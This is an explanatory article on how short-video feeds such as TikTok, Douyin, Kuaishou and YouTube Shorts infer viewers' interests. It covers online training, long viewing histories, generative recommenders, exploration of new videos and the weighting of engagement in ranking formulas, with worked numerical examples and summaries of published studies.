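All these corrections depend on past views, which a new video doesn't have. A platform can still analyse its images, sound and text. If a clip shows a potter's wheel and wet clay, and the caption mentions glaze, software can group it with other pottery videos before anyone has watched it.

ShareChat, which receives about 2 million new posts a day, tested how much this helps. The platform normally learns a 32-number embedding for each post from users' reactions. Saket and colleagues trained a model on popular posts, for which they had both the content and a reliable embedding. The model then estimated the embedding of a new post from its images, sound and text alone. The researchers compared this model with a simpler method that gave every new post the average embedding of popular posts in its genre.

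Users played 26.3% of new videos almost to the end with the genre average and 28.7% with content analysis. Likes, shares and similar actions rose from 9.9 to 14.5 per 1,000 views. An offline test paired a video that a user had played almost to the end with one that the same user had not. The genre average ranked the pairs correctly about 61% of the time and content analysis about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Content analysis is therefore useful but still a weak guide to what a person will watch, and it can identify a video's topic more easily than its quality.

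TikTok lists a video's sounds, hashtags, length, posting time and region among its inputs, as well as its creator's language setting. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) summarises descriptions from outside the company that also mention image recognition and text that appears in the video.

### How much does each signal count?

Researchers have tried to measure the weight of each signal with scripted accounts. In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman ran accounts in pairs. Both accounts scrolled through the same number of posts, but one also followed creators, liked posts or watched some posts longer. The more the two feeds diverged, the stronger the signal appeared to be.

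Following had the largest effect. Liking and watching longer had such similar effects that the paper's abstract and results rank them in different orders. About two-thirds of the posts differed even between accounts that behaved identically. Liking posts at random had less effect than liking posts on particular subjects or by particular creators. This makes sense because a single like for a pottery clip could be for the pottery, the music or the creator, while ten likes for pottery clips with different music and creators suggest that the viewer likes pottery.

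Vombatkere and colleagues reached a similar ranking with real users. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the quarter with the least personalised feeds. Followed accounts supplied 30% of the videos in the first group's feeds and 2% in the second's. The groups differed less in how much of each video they watched, 93% against 84%, and hardly at all in how often they skipped within a second.

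However, this comparison is partly circular. A video could count as personalised because it shared a hashtag with something the user had recently liked, so people who like many videos would get more such matches even if TikTok ignored their likes.

When *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated the scripted tests in early 2025, watching had the strongest effect on recommendations, followed by following an account. Watching only part of a video on a chosen subject had little effect, and watching the whole video twice had only slightly more effect than watching it once. Watching it four times clearly increased the share of videos on that subject. Liking seemed to work slowly. The share of matching videos fell until the account had seen about 1,000 videos, then rose above the share for watching.

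The results for likes and follows are doubtful, though, because the accounts used TikTok's website. The data TikTok later supplied recorded almost exactly what the accounts had watched, but for most of them it lacked the likes and follows. If TikTok never registered the likes, they cannot explain the late rise. The change since 2021 may therefore reflect a new algorithm, missing data or the different test design. Scripted accounts in the mobile app, as used in *AutoLike* (2025), are a better way to test likes but harder to build.

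Search may also be a strong signal. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) gave accounts a political leaning to prepare for another experiment. Passively watching partisan videos did not shift the recommendations enough, so they had 20 accounts search for partisan channels and watch 10 videos from each, 50 a day for three days. The For You feed then matched the intended leaning for 17 of the accounts. The test cannot isolate the effect of searching, because the accounts also watched several videos in a row from a few prominent channels.

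These audits do not show which single action counts most. But the donated histories contain more than 100 views for every follow, so watching could supply most of what TikTok learns about a user even if one follow counts more than one view.

### Attention without enjoyment

Suppose Ben watches a video claiming that a common pottery glaze is poisonous, first in alarm and then again to catch the name of the chemical, before opening the comments to see whether the claim is true. A system using only watch time would infer that Ben loved the video. Correcting for the video's duration would strengthen that mistaken inference, because Ben watched far longer than people usually watch clips of that length. Someone who replays a confusing video to work out what happened leaves the same record.

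A model that separates positive from negative reactions might do better, but it has to learn the difference from likes, dislikes and surveys, and most views come with none of these. Platforms can survey more people, as Meta does to find out whether videos match viewers' interests, but they cannot ask after every clip.

Boeker and Urman saw this as a problem for users' control as well as for accuracy. Ben can withdraw a like or unfollow an account, but he cannot undo having watched the glaze video. They proposed that TikTok show users a detailed, regularly updated list of the interests it has inferred and let them edit it. Ben could then keep pottery on his list and delete poisoning scares.

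## How the estimate of a viewer's interests is updated within minutes

A short-video platform can change its estimate of a viewer's interests during a single session, so an editable list of inferred interests, like the one Boeker and Urman proposed, would need constant revision. Suppose Carla has just joined and finishes three cooking videos in a row. The platform can use those three completed views in two ways before it chooses her next batch of videos.

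A feed can update its estimate of a viewer's interests without retraining the model, because the model takes the viewer's recent actions as part of its input. In earlier training on other people's histories, the model learned that someone who has just finished three cooking videos will probably finish a fourth. Watching those three videos changes the input, which changes the prediction.

The platform can also change the model itself through online training, which treats each action as a new example and slightly adjusts the model's numbers, including its embeddings, so that they would have predicted the action better. Adjusting Carla's embedding affects only her feed, but adjusting a video's embedding affects everyone who might see it.

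The two methods differ in how easily a platform can undo their effects. If Carla deletes a video from her history, the platform can leave it out of the model's next input. But if the model has already been trained on her viewing of that video, the adjustment remains until later examples outweigh it or engineers retrain the model without that example.

### A worked example with one topic

The simplest form of online training uses one number for the viewer and one for each video. Let u be Carla's number, which starts at 0, and let every cooking video have v = 1. The predicted probability that Carla finishes a cooking video is

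p = σ(u·v)

Here u·v is the dot product, which is ordinary multiplication when u and v are single numbers. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.5, large positive numbers into values close to 1, and large negative numbers into values close to 0.

After each video, the system adjusts Carla's number:

u ← u + η(y − p)v

The value of y is 1 if Carla finished the video and 0 if she skipped it, so y − p is the error in the prediction. The learning rate, η, which is 0.5 in this example, determines how far one error moves the number.

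| Video | Prediction before | Carla's response | Change in u | New u | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Finished | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.56 | Finished | +0.22 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | Finished | +0.19 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | Skipped | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Each finished video raises the prediction by less than the one before, because the prediction was already closer to the actual outcome. The skip has the largest effect because the model was predicting a finish by then. It lowers the prediction by more than the third video raised it, but the prediction stays above its starting point of 0.50.

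A higher learning rate makes the feed adapt faster, but it also makes the feed react more strongly to actions that don't reflect the viewer's interests. With η = 2, the three finished videos would raise the prediction to 0.87, and the single skip would lower it to 0.54. That would suit Carla if she were tired of cooking, but not if she had skipped the video because the doorbell rang.

Real systems use far more dimensions, so one response also changes predictions about other subjects. Suppose a second number happens to reflect how quiet a video is, and a cooking video has the embedding (1, 0.5). If Carla starts at (0, 0) and finishes the video, the same rule with η = 0.5 moves her to (0.25, 0.125). Although she has never watched a quiet pottery video, the prediction for one at (0, 1) then rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

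### Why a few views can say so much

Three videos would reveal little about Carla if she were the platform's only user, but the platform already has data on many other people's responses to the same videos.

Suppose 5% of users are keen cooks, who finish 80% of the cooking videos they see, while everyone else finishes 30%. Each cooking video that Carla finishes multiplies the odds that she is a keen cook by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Three of them multiply the odds by about 19, which raises the probability from 5% to 50%. Three videos are enough to do this because the platform has already estimated the 80% and the 30%, perhaps from millions of views by other people. It can now try showing Carla other videos that keen cooks tend to finish, perhaps about gardening or sharpening knives.

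Recommenders usually get the same benefit from embeddings, which are lists of numbers, instead of named groups. Videos that appeal to the same people end up with similar numbers, so a new viewer's first few responses place that viewer near others with similar tastes.

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that gives each YouTube video a short code based on its images, sound and text. Google trained the coding so that videos people often watch together would get similar codes. In a simplified test that left out the viewer's own watch history, the model's top ten predictions included the video the viewer chose 14.4% of the time. Without the information about which videos people watch together, the figure fell to 12.6%.

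### Monolith, ByteDance's system from 2022

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) explained how ByteDance could run online training on a very large scale. ByteDance has since described quite different recommenders, so the paper is better evidence of how the company solved the problem in 2022 than of how TikTok works now.

Monolith's first feature was a separate embedding for each user and video. Many recommenders save memory by making unrelated users or videos share an embedding, so one person's response can alter the predictions for another. Monolith did not create embeddings for users and videos that had appeared only a few times, and it deleted the embeddings of those that had been inactive for a set period. Separate embeddings made predictions more accurate on both a public set of film ratings and ByteDance's own data.

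The system also had to match each action to the recommendation that led to it. When a platform shows Carla a video, it records the facts behind the recommendation, which engineers call features. Her response arrives later in a separate data stream. Monolith gave both records the same key so that a program could join them into one training example. It kept recent features in memory and older ones on disk, because some responses, such as a purchase, can come days later.

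Finally, Monolith had to send the updated numbers to the machines that served recommendations. The whole model took up several terabytes, too much to copy every few minutes, so Monolith tracked which embeddings had changed and sent only those. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each changed in a minute, it sent about 400 megabytes. ByteDance copied the rest of the model, which all users share and which changes slowly, once a day when traffic was lowest. A change in Carla's embedding could affect her recommendations within minutes, while the shared part of the model might be a day old.

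Liu and colleagues tested the value of frequent updates on a public dataset of seven days of responses to online advertisements. They trained a model on the first five days and simulated online training on the last two. They measured accuracy by AUC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen ad that someone clicked above one that nobody clicked. Guessing scores 50, and a perfect ranking scores 100.

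| How often the model in use received updates | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Never during the two days (batch training) | about 79.43 |
| Every 5 hours | 79.66 |
| Every hour | 79.78 |
| Every 30 minutes | 79.80 |

Updating the model every half hour made it slightly better at ranking ads than batch training did. Out of 10,000 pairs of ads, it would put about 37 more in the right order. Updating every five hours achieved nearly two-thirds of that gain, and shortening the interval from an hour to half an hour added almost nothing.

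In a live test over seven days on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14–18% compared with batch training, a far larger gain than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues do not report either model's AUC or say how old the batch model was, so it is hard to tell why the gain was so much bigger.

Both tests concerned advertisements, and neither measured TikTok's feed. The paper names BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance offers to other businesses, as the product that uses Monolith. Liu and colleagues argue that users' interests "could shift their zeal every next minute", which sounds plausible for short videos, but they did not test the claim on them.

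### Longer viewing histories

More recent papers from the large platforms focus more on the model's input, especially on giving it a much longer record of each viewer's actions. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the database behind recommendations on TikTok and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. It reports that ByteDance's models used histories of about 50 actions in 2023 and 100,000 in 2025. By September 2026, some of the company's systems kept 800,000 actions per user. These are rough internal figures for several products, so they do not establish how much history For You uses.

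When a user needs new recommendations, the database combines the user's latest actions with the older record. It keeps recent actions in full but can condense older ones. In an example from the paper, a user watches an item for two seconds and clicks on it, then two minutes later watches it for five seconds and likes it. The database later merges the two records into one that keeps only the longer watch time, the click and the like.

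Even the newest record can be incomplete, because network delays can hold up reports of a viewer's actions, and some information about longer videos arrives minutes or hours late. These delays also complicate training. Suppose Carla likes a video, but the like reaches the database just after the platform has chosen her next one. If engineers later train the model as though the like had been available, it will learn to rely on information it won't have when choosing videos. Zhu and colleagues' system avoids this by saving the latest part of the history with each recommendation, along with a marker of which actions had arrived.

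To use such a long history, a model has to work out which parts matter for the video it is considering. Many newer systems do this with attention, a calculation that is also central to the language models behind chatbots. Suppose the candidate is a video about baking bread, and Carla's history contains a cooking video she finished, a travel video she finished and a football video she skipped. The model gives each past action a match score s, here 2, 1 and 0, and converts the scores into weights:

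weight of action i = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The cooking video gets a weight of 0.67, the travel video 0.24 and the football video 0.09. The model then combines its representations of the three actions in those proportions. If the candidate were a football video, the skip would probably get the largest weight. The same history therefore produces a different summary for each candidate, whereas a single embedding for Carla would stay the same.

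*LONGER* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach at ByteDance to histories of up to 10,000 actions. The model estimates the probability that the user will click on or buy an item. To save computing time, it merges neighbouring actions into groups and concentrates its most detailed calculations on some of them. Choosing the most recent groups worked slightly better than choosing groups spread evenly over the history.

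In the same paper's tests on data from Douyin's advertising system, an older attention model improved AUC by 0.87% over a baseline when it used only the latest 50 actions, and by 1.21% when it used a longer history. The latest 50 therefore supplied about 70% of the improvement. In live tests of LONGER itself, orders per user from short videos rose by 4.6%, but these tests ran in Douyin's advertising and shopping services, not its main feed.

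In *Make It Long, Keep It Fast*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar model on the main Douyin feed. It takes in up to 10,000 past actions and predicts whether the viewer will finish a candidate video. It compares the candidate with every past action but does not compare the past actions with one another, which would take much more computation. Increasing the history from 500 to 10,000 actions multiplies the model's computation by about 20, compared with about 114 for a standard design.

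In a month-long test, the people who used Douyin least seemed to increase their time in the app the most, by 2.0% compared with 1.1% for the most active users. A long history may help less active users by making up for a lack of recent evidence. Ten thousand actions cover more than a year for someone who watches 20 videos a day, but less than three weeks for someone who watches 500. The breakdown deserves some caution because the increase for all users together was 0.93%, lower than for any of the three activity groups.

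A long history could make an old interest harder to leave behind, since a pottery video that someone enjoyed last year can still count in favour of recommending another. It can also help the model detect that the interest has faded. *SlimPer* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Meta uses to rank Instagram Reels, which can process more than 10,000 past events and goes through the history several times. In the paper's example, an early pass finds that a user used to enjoy dog videos, and a later pass finds that the user has recently been skipping them. The model can then give the old interest less weight. The example explains the design but doesn't show how quickly dog videos disappear from anyone's feed.

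Histories are becoming more detailed as well as longer. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a model that also uses when in a video someone acted. A like near the end may mean more than a like in the first second, because the viewer has seen most of the video. Replacing the existing model with it raised watch time by 0.11% and the rate of interactions by 2.1%.

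### Models that generate the next recommendation

The models described so far score videos that an earlier stage has found. A generative recommender produces recommendations directly, much as a language model produces the next word. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced Kuaishou's separate retrieval and ranking stages with one such model, and watch time rose by 1.6%.

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou represents each video with three codes, because a platform with billions of videos cannot easily treat each one as a separate word. Software first turns the video's caption, speech, on-screen text and images into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for videos that attract the same viewers. The closest match among several thousand standard lists gives the first code. The software subtracts that match from the video's list, finds a second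 code for the remainder, and repeats the step for a third. The first code might loosely correspond to food, the second to baking and the third to sourdough, although nobody assigns these meanings.

The model's input includes the user's age and gender, the last 20 interactions, and 256 earlier ones that showed strong interest. It also includes a compressed record of up to 100,000 videos, in which one video represents a group of similar ones. If Carla skips a cooking video, the skip can affect the next recommendation. After 20 more interactions, perhaps a few minutes later, the skip is no longer among the recent interactions and remains only as a small part of the compressed record.

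For each request, OneRec generates 512 possible recommendations, and a second model chooses the best of them. In a one-week test, the generator alone matched Kuaishou's existing system on time spent in the app, but likes and follows fell by 2–3%. With the second model added, all of these measures rose.

OneRec combines the two kinds of fast learning. It takes Carla's latest actions as input, and Kuaishou keeps training it on live data. For this training, Kuaishou discards the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time, so the model learns mostly from sessions that held people's attention.

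*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the next version, which also learns from live data "to capture users' real-time interest changes". A further training step uses viewers' reactions as rewards. A video earns +1 if its watch time, adjusted for duration bias, is in the top quarter, and −1 if the viewer explicitly disliked it. Everything else earns 0, including an ordinary skip, so only an explicit dislike counts against a video in this step.

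YouTube's version, PLUM, starts from Gemini, Google's language model. Its input covers roughly the last 100 videos someone watched, including each video's channel, how much of it they watched and how long ago. It then outputs codes for videos the person might want next. Google keeps training the model on about 250 million examples a day, drawn from both new and older viewing data.

Gemini's general knowledge seems to help only slightly in predicting what a viewer will watch next. He et al. compared two models trained on YouTube data, one that started from Gemini and one that started from random numbers. The first model's top ten predictions included the next video watched 28% of the time, compared with 27% for the second.

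Companies have tested several of these systems on live users:

| Source | App | What the new system was compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Douyin | A model that picked out relevant parts of a 10,000-action history | Time in app +0.93%, finished videos +3.3% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite | The existing multi-stage system | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% |
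| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite | The first version of OneRec | Time in app +0.47% and +0.74% |
| He and colleagues | YouTube Shorts | The existing retrieval model, with an equal number of extra candidates | Click-through rate +4.96%, views +0.39% |

These gains look small, but Kuaishou regards even a 0.1% increase in time spent as significant. The rows can't be ranked because each new system replaced something different. They also show little about how much faster updates help, since the companies changed the model's design as well as how soon it received new information. Testing the effect of speed would require using the same model for two groups of viewers and withholding the last hour of viewing data from the model for one group.

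Generative models have not replaced the older pipeline everywhere. On YouTube, PLUM adds candidates to those from other retrieval models. At Kuaishou's Kwai Brazil, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that generated candidates account for 57% of the videos people see, but these candidates still go through separate ranking stages. Meta has also tested generative recommendation on Instagram Reels. In *LIGE-GR* (2026), when the model kept six options open at each step instead of one, the main gains were in likes and reshares.

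A generative model usually has to produce its codes one after another while tracking several possible sequences, and *GenRec* (2026), a paper about Netflix's recommender, warns that this can be too slow on a large scale. Netflix instead adapted a language model to rank a large set of existing candidates in a single pass. Generated codes can also fail to match any real video. This happened with fewer than 5% of PLUM's codes, but with more than half of OneRec's at one stage of its development, until Kuaishou began rewarding the model for producing valid ones.

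## How feeds test new videos and unknown interests

A feed can learn only from reactions to videos it has shown. Suppose Carla has finished 8 of the 10 cooking videos in her feed and 1 of 2 woodworking videos. A system that always picks the subject with the best record will show her only cooking from now on. It will never have the data to tell whether she is lukewarm about woodworking or just skipped a dull video, so its estimate of her chance of finishing a woodworking video will stay at 50%, however wrong that is.

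Exploitation means showing the video a viewer seems most likely to enjoy. Exploration means showing one whose appeal is uncertain, to learn from the response. An exploratory woodworking video takes the place of a safer choice, and Carla may get bored and close the app. But if she turns out to love woodworking, the platform can use that discovery for months.

### A rule for choosing what to test

One well-known way to make this trade is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives each subject a bonus for being uncertain:

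score = mean + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

The mean is the share of videos on subject i that Carla finished, nᵢ is the number of videos she has seen on that subject, n is the total number she has seen, which is 12, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Subject | Finished | Mean | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| Woodworking | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 2.08 |

Woodworking comes next, although its record is worse, because two videos are so little evidence. If Carla skips that video, woodworking's score falls to 1.64, still above cooking's, which is now 1.52. After a second skip it falls to 1.40, and cooking comes next. But the bonus for a neglected subject rises slowly as the total number of videos shown grows. If Carla then finished three cooking videos and skipped a fourth, woodworking would get another try. The rule tests an unpromising subject less and less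 often but never stops completely.

This example illustrates the idea. Nothing TikTok has published shows that For You uses this rule.

In Thompson sampling, another common method, the system draws a random number for each subject from the range of finishing rates that fit the evidence, then shows the subject with the highest number. The range for woodworking is wide, so its number is sometimes the highest. If the system starts by assuming one finish and one skip for every subject, it shows woodworking about 18% of the time.

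Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested a form of exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. Their system replaced the predicted probability that a viewer would finish a video with a random draw around that prediction. The draws varied most for new and less popular videos, so those videos got more chances to rank highly.

### New users

A recommender faces a cold start when a user or a video has little or no history. For new users, TikTok starts with the categories they choose or with popular videos. Its rules also ensure that the feed includes videos from creators in the user's region.

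Popular videos are a safe choice for newcomers but may reveal little about their interests. In the earlier example, each cooking video that Carla finished multiplied the odds that she was a keen cook by about 2.7. If she instead finishes a hit comedy clip that 90% of keen cooks and 85% of everyone else finish, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.06. A feed can infer interests faster from videos that divide its audience, but a newcomer is more likely to dislike them.

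### New videos and the "traffic pool"

Software can guess a new video's likely audience from its images, sound and caption, but somebody still has to watch it first. According to Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025), a new reel goes to followers and to a small group of non-followers who the system predicts will enjoy it. Instagram then shows the reels that do best to a slightly wider group, the best of those to a wider group still, and so on. Creators can also post a "trial reel", which only non-followers see at first.

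Instagram announced this system in April 2024. Before then, it ranked recommended reels mainly by how an account's followers responded to them. Instagram acknowledges in *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* that the largest accounts often got the most reach as a result. Neither post gives the size of the test groups or how well a reel must do to move up.

Creators often describe the testing of new videos as a series of exact steps. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a "traffic pool" in which a newcomer's video goes to about 100 people, then to about 500 if it beats the average for similar videos, and then to larger and larger audiences. The paper says these numbers are only illustrative, but such figures are easy to mistake for platform rules. Tech Brew (2020) reported a similar process at TikTok, with a small first audience and "algorithm purgatory" for videos that failed to impress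 it.

TikTok says in its own explainers that the feed deliberately includes some videos that don't match a user's expressed interests or haven't collected many likes, partly to learn what is popular with a wider range of people. It doesn't describe test groups or stages there, and it hasn't confirmed that a video must pass through a fixed series of them. Even without fixed stages, a video's view count could rise in bursts that look like stages to creators. When early viewers finish the video, online training raises its predicted appeal to similar people, and more of them see it.

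### Why large accounts still gain

TikTok says follower count is not a direct factor in its recommendations, but large accounts can still get more views because the system uses follow relationships. Following a potter can raise the predicted chance that Ben will like the potter's next clip. If the potter has 200,000 followers, the prediction may be higher for each of them, even if the formula doesn't include the follower count.

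Followers also provide evidence sooner. Suppose 1% of a potter's followers see a new clip in its first hour. An account with 200,000 followers would get 2,000 viewers, enough to estimate the share who finish it to within about two percentage points, while an account with 200 followers would get two, too few to tell whether they stopped because of the clip or because they were interrupted. Early evidence isn't always favourable, though, since the TikTok users who donated their histories were slightly less likely to finish a video if they followed its creator.

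Some systems build this advantage into the first step. *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) describes a method from Meta that first uses the social graph to offer a new video to the creator's connections. It then uses the interest graph to find people whose past behaviour resembles that of the early viewers who responded. In large live tests, the method increased the distribution of new videos by 36% without lowering their engagement rate. A creator with few connections presumably gets less from the first step.

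### How much of TikTok's feed was exploration?

Vombatkere and colleagues tried to measure the balance between exploitation and exploration from outside, using the first 1,000 videos in the donated viewing records of 220 people. They labelled a video as exploitation if it matched the person's past behaviour in at least one of seven ways. For example, it might share a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos the person had liked, or come from the same creator as one the person had watched to the end. They labelled everything else as exploration.

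Some matches happen by chance because many videos share hashtags. The researchers estimated how many by swapping the videos that different people had seen at the same point in their feeds. They also applied the labels to their five scripted accounts, which had watched, skipped and liked videos and followed other accounts without regard to subject.

| Feed | Share of videos that matched past behaviour |
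|---|---|
| Real users | a little over 50% |
| Scripted accounts | 31% |
| Shuffled records | 20% |

Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that past behaviour explained between 30% and 50% of the videos. The lower figure is roughly what remains after subtracting the chance matches from the real users' figure. The share stabilised after roughly the first 100 videos. Liking and following were most strongly associated with a personalised feed.

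The remaining 50–70% is better read as an upper limit on deliberate exploration, because it can include exploitation. If TikTok shows Carla a knife-sharpening video because other keen cooks enjoyed it, that is exploitation, even if the video shares no hashtag with anything she has watched. The figure also dates from December 2022 and January 2023, when the scripted accounts ran.

### What exploration costs and what it returns

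Platforms can measure exploration directly, but an ordinary experiment tends to undervalue it. If half the users get a feed with more untested videos, they skip more videos right away, while the benefits take longer to appear. Once these users have discovered a good video, the system can also recommend it to the other half, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

Google researchers dealt with the leak by dividing the videos as well as the users. In such a test, 5% of users might see only one 5% of the videos, while a control group of the same size sees only a different 5%. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, used this design for a month on a platform with billions of users. They reserved one place among the recommendations for a new or little-watched video and filled it as follows:

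1. A model picked 50 candidates whose content suited the user.
2. A filter removed videos that had already received enough responses to compete in the main system, which the researchers called graduation.
3. Thompson sampling cut the rest to 10.
4. The platform's main ranking model chose one.

Total time on the platform fell by 0.12%, while time spent on small creators' content rose by 5.5%. Creators in the test group also began uploading more, and the gap was still widening when the month ended.

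Su and colleagues ran a similar test on a short-video platform and tracked how videos performed after they left the reserved places. The number of videos that received more than 100 positive responses within a week more than doubled, and the number that passed 10 million within three months rose by 54%. This is good evidence that the ordinary system had overlooked videos with very large potential audiences.

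The benefit to viewers is harder to establish. For four weeks, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the platform's videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users, as estimated by a model trained on surveys, fell, and the drop grew over time. The researchers inferred that a larger supply of discoverable videos helps. This is plausible but indirect, since removing random videos is not the exact opposite of discovering new ones. In their more direct six-week test of random draws in the ranking stage, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

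More recent work tries to waste fewer tests by choosing subjects better. There are thousands of subjects Carla has never seen, and viewing data may not suggest which to try first. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to choose, since it can draw on general knowledge. The researchers first tried training the model on viewers' reactions, but it learned to suggest popular words such as "cat" and "toys" repeatedly. They then left that model to make varied suggestions and trained a second one to choose among them. The combination showed people more unfamiliar subjects than any other part of the platform's recommender, and both viewing and the number of active users rose.

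Subjects close to a viewer's known interests seem to be a good place to look for new ones. In *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that viewers were more satisfied when the next video moved to a different narrow topic within the same broad area, such as pasta after bread, than when it stayed on the same narrow topic.

The overall gains are small. *NEXT* (2026) reports that adding a source of reasoned follow-up suggestions to a short-video app with about 100 million users raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown by 0.51%. In Wang, Huang and colleagues' *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model summarised each person's interests and proposed new ones, and watch time on Google's video platform rose by 0.04%. The system showed videos from the proposed interests 41% less often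 than videos from existing ones, but viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The ranking model had probably let through only the most promising new suggestions, so this difference doesn't mean that people prefer the unfamiliar.

These tests lasted weeks, which may be too short. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from technology companies, reports that the effect of a ranking change on a social media platform's daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. A month-long test could therefore miss half of a gain or loss.

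A platform can also do well in the short term while exploring less. When Kuaishou introduced the second version of its generative recommender, likes and time in the app rose, but views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* presents this drop as a concern for the wider platform. Viewers would be unlikely to notice it, because they can't tell which videos they weren't shown.

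### An accidental test

One platform seems to have explored unintentionally. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app added a small bonus to these clips' scores for a randomly chosen group of users, and it removed the bonus once a user had received one clip. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

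Late-night use in the first group was 14.75% higher during the campaign week. Eight weeks later, after the bonus had ended, it was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had never learned that those users liked them. The sleep reminder tested that interest, and people's reactions changed later recommendations. In the following weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in the first group's feeds than in the other group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The researchers argue that the effect of a passing novelty would not have lasted so long or changed the shares of so many other subjects.

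Because the app assigned users at random, the increase is convincing, but the explanation is less certain. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than gaming's share, although the system had supposedly learned about celebrities. A week of later nights might also have become a habit, and people may watch different things at 3 a.m. Either way, users could not have known that one clip might have altered their feeds for two months.

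### Noticing that someone has changed

If Carla tires of cooking videos, her skips will show that, but not what she would rather watch, so the feed has to try other subjects to find out. *PersonaAct* (2026) tested how well feeds adapt by running simulated viewers on the Chinese video platforms Douyin, Kuaishou and Bilibili, then reversing their tastes once each feed had adjusted to them. The results depended on the viewer as well as the platform. On Douyin, one viewer scored two and a half times as high as the other on the paper's measure of how far a viewer could escape the old feed.

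The same testing can bring back a subject that someone has deliberately rejected. Suppose Carla used to watch diet videos and has spent a month skipping them. If the feed never shows her another, it will miss any real change of mind, but if it does, she may see the video on a bad evening and watch to the end. The system then has new evidence of interest, regardless of what she would have said she wanted. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* calls this "relapse" and tested how TikTok responded when scripted accounts went back to watching an unwanted topic.

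## What the ranking formula rewards and what viewers say they want

How much Carla's bad evening affects her feed depends partly on the value formula. Suppose the ranking model correctly predicts that she would watch another diet video to the end, but afterwards she would say she wished she hadn't. If the formula rewards only watch time, the video will score well.

The formula given earlier added up the probabilities of yes-or-no responses, such as finishing a video or liking it. Watch time is a number of seconds, so it needs its own term:

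score = Σ (wᵢ × P(action i)) + wₜ × E(watch time)

E(watch time) is the number of seconds the model expects the viewer to watch, and wₜ is the weight the company gives each second.

Suppose each expected second of viewing is worth 1 point. Video A is more likely to get a like, but video B will probably hold the viewer longer.

| Video | Chance of a like | Expected seconds | Score if a like is worth 50 | Score if a like is worth 150 |
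|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 15 + 12 = 27 |
| B | 3% | 20 | 1.5 + 20 = 21.5 | 4.5 + 20 = 24.5 |

B ranks first when a like is worth 50 points, and A ranks first when it is worth 150. The order changes at about 114 points, where A's higher chance of a like offsets B's extra eight seconds.

However accurate its predictions are, the company still has to choose which weights to use. Engineers can test which weights bring people back to the app most often, but judging weights by return visits is also a policy choice. The choice of weights can also change what people post. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube ranked videos before 2012 by how likely people were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time.

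### TikTok's formula in 2021 and X's in 2026

In 2021, an employee who was uneasy about sad videos in TikTok's recommendations gave The New York Times an internal document titled "TikTok Algo 101". It explained the feed to less technical staff. Gizmodo reproduced the formula that the newspaper printed, which in the notation used here is:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

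TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic. The newspaper did not define the terms, but *What Makes TikTok Tick* plausibly interprets P and E as predictions about the viewer and V as the value the company puts on each response. The document described the formula as "highly simplified" and suggested adjustments, such as lowering the scores of videos that beg for likes or belong to a category the viewer had already watched that day.

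Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* listed the document's four goals as user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. The "ultimate goal" was more daily active users, which TikTok pursued through time spent and retention (whether people come back). The document is good evidence of what TikTok was aiming for in 2021, but it gave no values for the V terms, so outsiders could not tell how many seconds of viewing a like was worth.

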